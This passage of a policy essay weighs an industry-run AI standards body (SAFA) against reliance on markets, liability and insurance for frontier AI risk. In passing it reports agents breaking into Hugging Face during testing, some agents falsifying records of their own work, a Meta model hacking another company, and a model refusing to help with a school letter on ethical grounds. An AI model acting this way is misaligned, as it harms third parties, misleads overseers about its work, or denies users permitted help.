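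The comparison with Wall Street also tends to obscure how much an AI standards body would depend on each member's fees. FINRA collects fees from thousands of brokerages, so it can risk angering any one of them. Perhaps half a dozen companies would fund an AI body, and losing one could sharply reduce its budget. Compulsory fees would remove that risk, but a voluntary body cannot impose them.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the plan with Amodei's proposed aviation-style agency and with Altman's idea of an American-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. All three leaders would apply the rules only to a small class of very capable models. They disagree over whether the government alone should make the final decisions.

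### From the July proposal to SAFA

Three days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan for a new regulator based on FINRA, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, under which the regulator would have reported to the SEC.

The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information, attributes this to opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang. Zuckerberg had reportedly phoned Trump to advise against the idea. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

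The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* broke the news of the talks on 13 September, and CNN followed with an account from its own sources. According to that account, carried in Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, Hassabis's essay prompted the talks, which began before Coxon resigned or Amodei published his first essay on pacing. OpenAI soon confirmed that it was working with the other two companies on the idea, as CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reported.

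On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies had decided to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, and certify auditors. It would also spell out how labs should carry out the safety promises they have already made, because an auditor cannot do much with a promise to test models "thoroughly" until someone defines the word.

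李 reports that the founders had not agreed whether SAFA should run tests itself or how it would divide the work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that already tests some frontier models. They had not settled the membership rules either. The first round of assessments would probably not cover Meta and many developers of open-source models, but SAFA could include them later if their models became capable enough. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had not said what enforcement powers SAFA would have.

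| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, according to press reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Member firms | Mostly the industry | Unknown |
| Government supervisor | The SEC | Yes, but he names no agency | None |
| Participation | Compulsory for brokers that deal with the public | Voluntary at first, compulsory later | Undecided |
| Main work | Rules on conduct | Testing models before release | Standards for tests, incident reports and auditors |
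| Sanction | Fines or expulsion | None at first, later exclusion from the US market | Unknown |

A search of the news up to early December found no reliable report that SAFA had launched, although its founders' target date had not yet passed. The companies that signed the White House Accord, including all three founders, have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Unless SAFA opens very soon, they will choose those auditors before it can certify anyone.

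Hassabis has also supported a looser effort in Britain, the Dumfries House Principles for AI, which King Charles III presented on 4 December. The National calls Hassabis their most notable backer in the technology industry. Under the principles, developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but the principles are not meant to form the basis of a regulatory system.

### Musk, Nadella and the forum that already exists

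Musk's plan to let competitors examine each new model for a week or two before release has clear advantages. Engineers at a rival lab know how such models tend to fail and have a strong incentive to look for faults. The labs could also start at once, without hiring anyone or waiting for a new institution.

Competitors examining each other's products would have motives other than safety. A lab could exaggerate a danger to delay a rival's product, and it would get an early look at that product. Labs might also go easy on one another, since each would soon be examined itself. A neutral party would still have to decide what happened when one lab called another's model unsafe. Musk appears open to a standards body. In June he jokingly suggested the name "AIAIAI" for an AI regulator, but in July he called Hassabis's framework "a good starting point for discussions", as TechCentral reported.

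Nadella is concerned about who runs the process. He welcomed Hassabis's essay in July, saying the aim should be to promote innovation and choice "while avoiding any one model drop that breaks the world". In September he supported evaluators and pacing, but insisted that a handful of labs must not control the process. Microsoft has a commercial interest in that condition, because a cloud company benefits when its customers can choose among many models. The condition is still reasonable, and SAFA does not obviously meet it. Three labs are deciding who will lead SAFA and what it will do, and SAFA will then decide which of their competitors' models need assessment.

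Microsoft already belongs to a broader group, the Frontier Model Forum, which it founded with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023. xAI was the only major frontier lab outside the Forum in July, according to TechCentral. The Forum publishes guidance on safety practices and lets members share what they learn. It does not decide whether a model is fit for release and cannot punish members that ignore its guidance. SAFA's founders want an organisation that could implement standards and perhaps run tests itself.

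One person who had worked with the Forum doubts that another organisation will help much. According to 李, this person thinks companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new institution. SAFA's founders could address this doubt by publishing what would happen to a lab that failed an assessment, since the Forum has never had to answer that question.

### Why leave it to the industry?

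The main argument for an industry body is that the people who understand frontier models mostly work for the labs or could easily get jobs there. Hassabis wants the body to have substantial funding so it can attract some of them and afford the computing power for large-scale tests. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the people building the models. According to ETV Bharat, industry insiders also worry that CAISI lacks the money and expertise to examine increasingly complex systems. These insiders have an interest in saying so, but Amodei concedes much the same about regulators in general.

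A standards body that revises its tests every quarter could also respond to a new danger within months, much faster than Congress. This would have been useful in 2026, when agents unexpectedly organised themselves through a message board. Few people drafting a test in 2024 would have thought to look for that.

These are good reasons to want a well-paid technical staff that is free to change its tests, but weaker reasons to let the industry run it. The government could charge the labs a compulsory fee and hire the same experts, as the US Food and Drug Administration charges companies for reviewing new medicines. Congress could also write broad duties into law and leave the details to a regulator. Industry control is attractive mainly because it could start sooner, and in the autumn of 2026 the White House was not offering anything else.

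The obvious objection is that the labs would fund and partly staff the organisation that judges them. Its employees might hope to work for a lab later, and its managers would know that it depended on the labs' money. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, according to Stan. CNA reported that Bernie Sanders called for "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry".

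The list of possible leaders for SAFA shows how hard it is to find experts with no ties to the labs or evaluators. 李's candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. The companies had not approached everyone on the list. Both candidates know the subject very well, but Barnes could end up helping to set the rules for certifying evaluators such as METR, and Christiano already has a role at an organisation linked to one of the labs that SAFA would assess. Recusal rules could address some of these conflicts, but they would also keep the best-informed people out of important decisions.

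Hassabis proposes a standards body with a board made up mostly of independent experts, with the remaining seats shared by representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Its staff would write tests that the labs had not seen, and outside auditors would help with the assessments. The federal government would oversee the body. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic made a similar argument in September. They said industry practices could prevent a "race to the bottom" if the labs developed them alongside government oversight.

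That is a fair answer for the body Hassabis described in July, provided that the labs do not appoint the independent members themselves. His essay leaves that point open. The answer is much less convincing for SAFA, because an independent board can resist pressure from the companies that fund it only while they keep paying, and without a federal supervisor nobody could make them continue.

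## The case for competition, liability and existing law

Zuckerberg and Huang, whose opposition reportedly stalled the White House's plan for a regulator, agree that AI should be safe. They think labs already have enough reason to make it safe, because customers abandon products that behave badly and courts make companies pay for the damage they cause. Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, makes a similar argument. Zuckerberg and Huang both still see some role for government.

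### Customers as a check on the labs

In a post on 15 September, Zuckerberg wrote, "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them," according to *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A user can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent that misreads an instruction may delete files or spend money before anyone notices. Customers therefore have more reason to care about reliability as labs move from chatbots to agents.

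Zuckerberg expects trust and alignment to distinguish one company's models from another's, as Mathur reports. If he is right, alignment research is a form of product development, and a lab that spends extra time on it should gain customers. Amodei fears that a lab that slows down alone will lose customers instead. Zuckerberg also points to the damages a lab would owe if its systems caused harm. He believes that competition and liability together give each company enough reason to act on its own, according to CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026).

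He had already made the argument at greater length on 10 August in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He defines alignment as helping people pursue their own goals, within legal and safety limits, and complains that most labs use it to enforce a central set of values. His example is a leading model that refused to help with a letter to parents at a school on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical. He argues that people will not trust such an agent with sensitive tasks, so if billions of people come to use and scrutinise personal agents, labs must by then have solved alignment with each person's interests.

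The last step is weaker than it looks. Customers can punish only the faults they notice. METR's investigators found that some agents in the July incident had falsified records of their own work, and a customer who received the finished task might have been satisfied. An agent can also serve its user faithfully while harming someone else, in which case the user has no reason to switch to a rival.

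Meta took in US$59.36 billion from advertising in one quarter, according to PPC Land, and wants to offer AI agents to billions of people, so any rule that delayed releases would directly cost it money.

### The Muse delay

Zuckerberg's best evidence is that Meta held back its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security, without asking other labs to wait as well. "We just did it as part of our day-to-day work," he wrote. The delay probably hurt Meta competitively, since in the August essay he calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable" because rivals copy each innovation within months.

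Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, suggested that the company might go further. In a post quoted by The Tribune, he wrote that Meta was rapidly increasing the share of its work devoted to alignment, and that alignment could be "the gating factor for scaling". A lab that acted on this would not train a larger model until it could align its current one, which is close to what Amodei means by pacing.

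However, Meta delayed only a release, and a lab can keep training more capable models while a finished product waits. Wang also wrote of Meta getting "closer to the frontier", so unlike Anthropic or OpenAI, it had no lead to give up. Outsiders have only Meta's own explanation for why the agent was late. Holding back one product also evidently did not make everything inside the lab safe. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that a Meta model hacked another company only days before the August essay appeared.

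Zuckerberg's post named two more steps that a lab can take without an agreement between companies. It can hire independent evaluators, and it can direct most of its computing power to products that serve people. In the essay he adds a third step, which is to have Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. He writes that no one, including him, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence, and he encourages other labs to adopt similar structures. This is a real concession from a chief executive, but he also describes Meta as "founder-controlled", and a founder with enough votes can usually replace directors who oppose him.

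### Many superintelligences instead of one

Customer pressure mostly concerns product quality. For the gravest dangers, Zuckerberg relies on what he calls a balance of power. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, he expects courts would reach fairer results than they do today. Similarly, he argues that a single owner of a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to find and fix the flaws in their own systems. He therefore thinks the most dangerous course is for a lab to train a powerful model and keep it to itself.

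The essay includes several requests of government and industry:

- Labs would give the government intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, along with engineers to help it repair critical systems.
- Officials would control the production and distribution of dangerous biological and chemical materials, which Zuckerberg considers easier to control than knowledge.
- Regulators would approve new treatments faster.
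- The industry would adopt some version of Meta's arrangement for reviewing releases.

Sharing checkpoints would let officials see a model while it was still in training, earlier than under Hassabis's plan, in which a lab submits a model up to 30 days before release. But officials would have no power to hold the model back, and Zuckerberg opposes a "rigid process and review timeline" for every model.

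He bases his view of biological risk on history. People have been able to synthesise harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done much damage with them, perhaps because doing so is less profitable than hacking. He would change course if harmful examples began to appear, which is a sensible policy if the first example does little damage.

Zuckerberg writes that once AI systems can improve themselves, any lab that does not give them a substantial amount of computing power "will inherently fall behind". This is close to Amodei's premise that a lab cannot hold back for long on its own, and it is hard to reconcile with the confidence of the September post. Zuckerberg's solution is for Meta and like-minded companies to build enough computing capacity to keep up in self-improvement while reserving the significant majority of it for people's own goals.

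A figure in the essay undermines this solution. Zuckerberg supposes that a self-improving system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. If its rivals made no similar gains, such a system would need only about 1% of the world's computing power to outweigh all of them combined. A large lab could devote most of its capacity to customers, as promised, and still have that much left for the system. Zuckerberg recognises the danger and says labs should "coordinate and adjust" at any sign of harmful behaviour, but he doesn't explain how they would do so without the kind of agreement he rejected a month later.

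### Huang's case for applying the law that exists

Huang puts less weight on customers and more on the duties of a manufacturer. In CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, he was asked why Americans should trust him when his company profits from the boom. He replied that Nvidia's success depends on AI being deployed safely.

CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed "as fast as we can"* reports that Jensen Huang wants companies to develop AI as fast as they can but never to sell a product before it is ready. At Dreamforce, he called the choice between speed and safety a false one. He argues that unsafe technology is not advanced technology, and that evaluation and alignment are part of progress in AI, as 董 reports in *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火*. He regards a model as software with an objective and no will of its own, so he sees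 unwanted behavior as a fault that engineers can find and fix.

The columnist Ezra Klein questioned Huang about this view in a New York Times podcast published on 23 September. Huang compared AI with robotaxis, which he said no company should put on the road before making sure they can drive safely. According to Clubic's *IA dangereuses*, Klein answered that OpenAI had not released the agents that attacked Hugging Face. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Huang then divided the July failure into two engineering problems. Testers had to isolate their agents properly, which he called containment, and tell the software which ways of reaching its objective were off limits, which he called alignment. He said "we have to shut the labs down" if a lab could not contain its experiments at all.

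Taken literally, that is more drastic than anything Amodei proposes. A responsible company could close its own lab, but if a company refused, somebody would need the legal authority to close it. A judge might order a halt, but would first need convincing evidence of danger from people outside the lab, who generally know the least about what happens there.

Klein also cited the lab employees' open letter, which describes intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Huang rejected the premise, saying "These are companies with agency" and that nobody was forcing them to launch untested products, in an exchange quoted by Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*. But he supported the letter's call for third-party safety auditors.

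Nvidia, Huang said, puts about 80% of its effort into verification (checking that a chip works as intended) and 20% into design. Labs do roughly the reverse, with 80% going to capability. Huang expects the proportions to flip, and thinks the computing power used for evaluation could grow tenfold. If a lab now spends 80 units on capability and 20 on safety checks, a tenfold rise in the checks would bring them to 200 units, or 71% of the new total, without any cut to capability work. To reverse the split on a fixed budget, the lab would have to cut capability work by three quarters, a very severe form of pacing. Nvidia would sell more chips in the first case, so it has a commercial reason to prefer it. The comparison is also limited because engineers check a chip against a detailed specification, and nobody has written a complete description of how an agent should behave in every situation.

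Huang told CBS that product liability law and the laws against unauthorised access to computers were sufficient. "Apply that first," he said. In the Klein interview, he mentioned criminal as well as civil liability.

In *A Well Traveled Path Forward for AI Products*, the newsletter writer decadeseven explains how liability can influence companies before anyone sues. Carmakers test accelerators and recall faulty cars partly because they know what an injury claim would cost. A court asks whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable, whether a reasonable design, warning or safeguard could have reduced the risk, and whether the company's failure contributed to the injury. Nobody has to decide in advance which safeguard is best. Suppose a fault has a 2% chance of causing US$1 billion in damage, and extra testing would halve that chance. The testing would save US$10 million in expected damages,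 so a company that expects to pay in full should do it if it costs less than that.

Liability is attractive partly because a company knows more about its product than any official does, and the prospect of paying damages gives it a reason to use that knowledge. That incentive depends on the company expecting to pay in full. Klein objected that legal responsibility had not stopped financial firms from taking the risks that led to the 2008 crisis.

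### No relief from existing law

Huang objects to the labs seeking relief from existing law in exchange for regulation. "When you're asking for regulation, don't ask for relief of the current ones," he told Klein, as CNA reported. He said he had never before heard chief executives claim that they needed exemptions from antitrust or product liability law to control their own pace.

The two exemptions should be considered separately. A liability shield would protect a company from paying for harm, perhaps as a reward for passing an official test. A company that passed would then have less reason to fix a danger the test had missed. Anyone who relies on liability has to oppose such a shield, and most people who want regulation should too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials have said AI firms asked for one, but they did not name the firms. Amodei's November outline would keep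 liability in full.

Amodei has asked for an antitrust waiver so that labs can work together on safety. People harmed by the labs could still sue under such a waiver. But the waiver could harm customers, since a joint decision to improve products more slowly looks the same whether companies make it for safety or for profit. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI already face an antitrust lawsuit over their plans to slow down.

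Huang supports new rules where existing ones fall short. He told Klein that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration should write more rules for robotaxis if current regulation is inadequate. "If there is something missing, then I would absolutely add more regulation," he said. According to Fortune (2026), he had also said in June that AI needed some government regulation and safety standards, with attention to national security. His statement to CBS that existing law suffices therefore seems to be about AI models in general and to leave room for rules on the products that companies build from them.

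### Sacks: a lab can decline to build it

Sacks similarly argues that if Anthropic and OpenAI believe superintelligence is too dangerous, the easiest way to avoid building it is to agree not to. "If you can't control it, then don't do it," he told CBS News. He says companies that cannot make their products safe should step aside for others who can. His past investments include SpaceX, which sells the Grok models, and Facebook, now Meta, both of which might benefit if Anthropic and OpenAI stepped aside.

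He also thinks slowing down would serve the labs' own interests. He wrote that they face enormous product-liability claims if a model enables a damaging cyberattack, and that the market already punishes models that behave unpredictably. In his view, it was good business after the Hugging Face attack to trade "some raw power for reliability and predictability".

This is awkward for his opponents, because a chief executive who says that the next model could endanger everyone, and then trains it, must justify doing so. Amodei answers that a rival would build it anyway. Sacks partly concedes this when he argues that a general pause would let China race ahead. But Anthropic's belief that a rival would build the model does not show that Anthropic must, and the company could at least say at what point it would stop regardless of its rivals.

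If labs agreed with one another not to build superintelligence, instead of each deciding alone, they would again need the sort of permission that Sacks and Huang object to. Sacks's wording obscures this difficulty.

In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that Sacks would rather have product liability restrain AI companies than an approval regime. She points to Europe, where strict liability rules take effect on 9 December. Under strict liability, an injured person has to show that a defective product caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Europe had to pass a law to get these rules, so someone who trusts liability more than licensing may still want new legislation.

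### Rules for use instead of development

Venture investors argue more generally in their policy papers that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI, not the development of models. They own shares in young companies that would have to pay to comply with any rules on development.

The argument starts from the fact that one model can serve many purposes. An engineer can use it to find and repair a flaw in a hospital's software, and a criminal can use it to find the same flaw and demand a ransom. A laboratory test can show that the model is able to find the flaw, but whether anyone has done wrong depends on how the model is used. Zuckerberg observes that Hugging Face relied on openly available models to help patch its systems after the attack.

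Regulating how AI is used also lets officials work on subjects they know. A road-safety agency understands braking distances and can set requirements for a robotaxi without first deciding how intelligent its software is. Fraud laws apply to a swindler whether or not a model wrote the fraudulent letters. Rules on development have to rely on a proxy for danger, such as the computing threshold in Anthropic's June proposal, and such a proxy could also cover a harmless model.

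The distinction works best when a person chooses to misuse a finished product. No such person was involved in the July attack on Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing its own models. Supporters can reasonably reply that a lab running an agent is also its user, and should be held responsible for a break-in as anyone else would be. That reply is less helpful for recursive self-improvement, where a lab may not break any rule about use until it has built something it cannot control.

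### The argument from ignorance

Approving a model before release requires predicting what it will do, and the people best placed to predict this often disagree. Huang wants Washington to stop letting "science fiction" shape policy, and warns that overreaction could slow the adoption of AI, according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026). In the Klein interview, he said that the 10% chance of societal destruction given by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, had no basis in science. He cited Hinton's earlier advice that hospitals stop training radiologists as a prediction that turned out badly wrong. Huang offered no better evidence for his own forecast of a "0% chance" that the world will end in 2030.

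The strongest form of the argument is that officials who do not know which danger will appear have to guess, while courts act after harm has occurred and can examine what went wrong. This reasoning does not depend on who is right about the risk of extinction. The worry about guessing kept Amodei from backing detailed regulation in 2023 and 2024.

But Huang's rule also requires a company to be able to tell when its product is unsafe. According to the summary of the interview in *黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026), one of Klein's main questions was what should happen if the labs themselves cannot judge. Huang answered that they should hold the product back until they are in control again, but this would not stop a lab that wrongly believes it is in control from shipping.

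Officials' ignorance is also a poor reason to oppose rules that would inform them. An agency can require a lab to report a break-in without fully understanding the lab's models. Zuckerberg's proposal to share checkpoints would teach officials a good deal, which suggests he thinks their ignorance can be partly remedied.

### Three claims that stand apart

Zuckerberg leans mainly on markets and Huang on the courts, while Sacks uses both. The doubt about regulators supports all three men when they resist approval before release. Speakers often run these claims together, yet each can be true where the others are false:

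| Claim | A case in which it holds alone |
|---|---|
| Markets reward safety | Businesses drop an agent that keeps deleting their files. Their contracts prevent them from suing, and a regulator would have understood the fault perfectly well. |
| Courts punish harm | An agent breaks into a company that is not its developer's customer. The victim wins damages, although the developer's own customers are content and a competent regulator could have spotted the weakness. |
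| Regulators know too little | An agency cannot tell whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. Customers never see the danger, and victims could not trace the harm to a particular model. |

In the third case, the regulator does lack the knowledge it needs, but nothing else restrains the danger either. Anyone who concludes that governments should add no rules must also show either that customers and courts restrain the gravest risks well enough, or that a clumsy rule would do more damage than the risk it left uncontrolled. Huang and Zuckerberg mostly argue that customers and courts are enough. Someone who doubts this could still oppose an approval regime, but would have to compare the harm from bad regulation with the harm from a catastrophe that neither customers nor courts had prevented.

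## Whether liability and competition restrain the gravest risks

Amodei fears a catastrophic swarm of agents within 6 to 12 months, while Huang sees a "0% chance" that the world ends in 2030. They could both be right, because they were discussing different risks. Amodei was describing an accident that would cost hundreds of billions of dollars but that almost everybody would survive. CBS News reports that Huang was replying to Jacob Coxon, who had claimed that AI developers believe their work could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

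Liability is poorly suited to an accident of that size, whoever is right about extinction. Few companies could pay for it, and the courts might not act in time to prevent it. A remedy that comes after the harm works well if the early accidents are small, because courts can then establish who was at fault, customers can leave, and other labs can correct the same mistake before it does much more harm. The Hugging Face attack was one such accident, and CBS News reports that OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September. Someone who expects the damage to grow slowly from this level can reasonably wait for the courts.

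Amodei expects it to grow quickly and to keep growing after his 6 to 12 months, which end in September 2027. In 2023, American states sued Meta over its effects on children, and they settled in August 2026. A lawsuit over the July attack that took as long would end in 2029.

Huang's estimate of zero also matters because the threat of damages makes a company careful only to the extent that its managers think an accident is likely. If they consider one impossible, the threat has no effect, however large the damages. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calls the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade "low" and puts it no higher than 10%. Under the same law, a lab run by someone who shared Huang's view would take very different precautions from one run by someone who shared Hubinger's.

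### When to rely on liability

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the Harvard economist Steven Shavell compared making companies pay for harm afterwards with setting safety requirements in advance. Which is better for society depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would manage to sue it, and what each system costs to run.

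A lab understands its own models better than an official does, which is usually a reason to prefer liability to regulation. But a lab can only act on what it knows, and in July OpenAI learned of the break-in at Hugging Face after Hugging Face did. The lab and the regulator may both be guessing about the gravest risks.

A company that cannot pay for the harm it causes has too little reason to prevent it. Once the damage exceeds everything the company owns, an accident ten times worse costs it nothing extra. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof".

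Victims also have to notice the harm, trace it to a company and prove the connection. Hugging Face could do this because the agents left records and OpenAI eventually identified them. If a model helped someone make a pathogen, investigators would have to trace the outbreak to a laboratory and then to a conversation with a chatbot. If the person had downloaded the model, there might be no record of the conversation.

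Liability is also normally cheaper to run than regulation, because courts act only when something goes wrong, while a regulator has to examine everyone, including the careful majority. This is a strong argument against inspecting every driver before every journey, but it is much weaker for frontier AI, where a regulator would have perhaps half a dozen labs to examine.

Shavell concluded that many dangerous activities need both liability and regulation. He also thought that complying with every regulation should not by itself shield a company from liability, since some companies pose more danger than the rules assume and can do more to reduce it. Amodei's November outline follows the same logic by keeping liability alongside a licensing law.

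### A worked example

The figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose a company can pay at most US$200 billion before it goes bankrupt, and that a precaution costing US$5 billion would halve the probability of an accident. If p is the probability, D the damage and W the most the company can pay, then

saving to society = ½ × p × D

saving to the company = ½ × p × (the smaller of D and W)

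| | 20% chance of US$100 billion in damage | 1% chance of US$2 trillion in damage |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage | US$20 billion | US$20 billion |
| Saving to society | US$10 billion | US$10 billion |
| What the company would pay after an accident | US$100 billion | US$200 billion |
| Saving to the company | US$10 billion | US$1 billion |
| Does the company take the precaution? | Yes | No |

The precaution would benefit society equally in both columns, by twice what it costs. The company takes it only against the smaller, likelier accident. Its managers need not be reckless or badly informed to decline it against the larger one, because it would cost US$5 billion and be worth only US$1 billion to the company, so shareholders would want them to decline.

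The precaution against the US$2 trillion accident would pay for itself only if the company could lose at least US$1 trillion. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are each worth more than that. Zuckerberg's confidence in liability is therefore better founded for Meta than for a lab with few assets besides its models. But a large company can put risky work into a subsidiary, and courts do not readily make the parent pay the subsidiary's debts. If an accident killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue, so the company's size would make no difference.

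Competition also gives the company a reason to skip the precaution. If the precaution takes two months as well as costing US$5 billion, the company loses two months of its lead, which Zuckerberg himself considers "incredibly valuable". Pringle points out that only a handful of companies are likely to lead the industry, and quotes Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The more a company would gain by finishing first, the more it stands to lose from each month of delay. Customer pressure would not offset this, because a customer could use an agent every day for years without encountering a fault that has a 1% chance of causing a disaster.

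### Making the company face the full cost

One reply from defenders of liability is that a company also stands to lose its reputation, and with it customers, staff and investors. This is a good answer for accidents that the company would survive, but it helps much less with the US$2 trillion accident, because a bankrupt company has already lost its customers and the value of its name. Besides any financial loss, the lab's managers would still fear for their own lives and their families. But this fear has not stopped people who take the danger seriously from building the systems.

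Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, offers a more ambitious reply in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system caused a small harm that could easily have been enormous, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the risk the company had taken, even if it had not acted maliciously. Weil would also hold developers strictly liable for certain dangerous systems and require them to carry insurance.

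Suppose the carelessness behind the 1% risk also carries a 30% chance of a near miss, a small accident that a court can deal with. In a US$2 trillion disaster, the company would leave US$1.8 trillion unpaid, and 1% of that is US$18 billion. If the court added US$60 billion to the damages for a near miss, the company's expected penalty would be 30% of that, also US$18 billion. The precaution would halve the expected penalty, saving the company US$9 billion on top of the US$1 billion it saved before. The company would then gain as much from the precaution as society does, and would take it.

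The proposal depends heavily on how common near misses are. If their probability were 5%, the court would have to award US$360 billion, which the company does not have. The near miss must also have the same causes as the disaster. Otherwise, a lab could avoid the penalty by preventing small accidents without reducing the risk of a large one, and a judge would have very little data to tell the difference.

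American courts would find it hard to award such sums anyway. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's compensation will seldom be constitutional. Amodei calls the economic damage from the July attack minimal. If it came to US$10 million, punitive damages of nine times that would be US$90 million, a small sum for a frontier lab. A company that expected to owe billions for each near miss would also have a strong reason not to report it. OpenAI disclosed its six additional incidents in September without facing such liability. Weil's plan would therefore work better alongside a legal duty to report incidents, enforced by someone able to verify compliance.

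### What insurers will cover

Compulsory insurance would deal with the company's inability to pay. If the company in the example had to insure itself against the whole US$2 trillion, a fair premium for a 1% risk would be US$20 billion. The precaution would cut the premium to US$10 billion, so the company would take it. With their own money at stake, insurers would also have reason to inspect the lab and refuse cover if they disliked what they found.

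Insurers for the gravest AI risks are hard to find. The American property and casualty industry has roughly US$1 trillion in surplus capital to cover hurricanes, fires, car crashes and everything else. Insurers also prefer to cover many separate risks, so that premiums from customers who had no accident pay for the few who did. But a fault in one widely used model could affect thousands of their customers on the same day.

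Insurers' behaviour so far suggests that this worries them. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some business policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that point. In October 2025 the newspaper reported that OpenAI had up to US$300 million of cover for new AI risks, equal to 0.3% of US$100 billion, though another of its sources disputed the US$300 million figure.

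Other insurers see a business opportunity. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025 for losses from AI tools that perform badly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded in San Francisco, checks AI agents against its own safety standard and arranges cover of up to US$50 million. These policies may make ordinary business agents much more reliable, but it would take 4,000 policies at the US$50 million limit to pay for US$200 billion in damage.

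Nuclear power shows what a government can do when private insurance runs out. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of an American reactor buys US$500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all US reactor owners share the excess, up to a combined total of about US$16 billion. They pay most of this only after an accident, so the money does not sit idle. Congress would decide what to do about any damage beyond the limit.

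A similar pool of six labs, each able to pay US$200 billion, would have US$1.2 trillion. The precaution in the example would then save the six labs a total of US$6 billion, more than it costs, but the lab that has to take it would still save only US$1 billion. The other five would have good reason to insist on it or pay for part of it. Nuclear power operators did something similar after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. AI labs might do the same if competition law allowed it, though it is hard to believe any government would let a single accident bankrupt all six.

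The Price-Anderson Act is also an awkward precedent for replacing regulation with liability. Operators need a federal licence and undergo constant inspection, and the Act caps their liability because companies were unwilling to build reactors without a cap. The cap is also low compared with the damage an accident can cause. In 2016 Japan's government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at 21.5 trillion yen (about US$190 billion at the time), more than ten times what the American pool would provide.

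### Chatbots in court

Liability does affect AI companies when the harm is on a smaller scale. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her case go ahead, including the claim that the app was a defective product, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

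That happened less than two years after the boy's death, and the company changed its product before any jury had heard the case. OpenAI introduced parental controls within weeks of being sued by another teenager's parents in August 2025. Public anger and pressure from politicians probably contributed, but Huang can fairly cite both cases as examples of existing law working.

Courts disagree about how much responsibility a company can pass to its users. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 after ChatGPT had falsely accused a radio host of embezzlement, partly because the company warns that its answers may be wrong. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) recounts that a German court held Google liable a year later for its AI search summaries. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and rejected the argument that users could check them for themselves. Schneier compares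 this with the old distinction between a telephone company, which is not liable for what callers say, and a newspaper, which is liable for what it prints.

In all these cases, a known person suffered a limited harm from a finished product, and the company could afford to pay. The cases are good evidence that lawsuits make chatbots safer for their users, but poor evidence about a botnet or a pathogen, where most of the victims would never have used the product.

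### What the European directive adds

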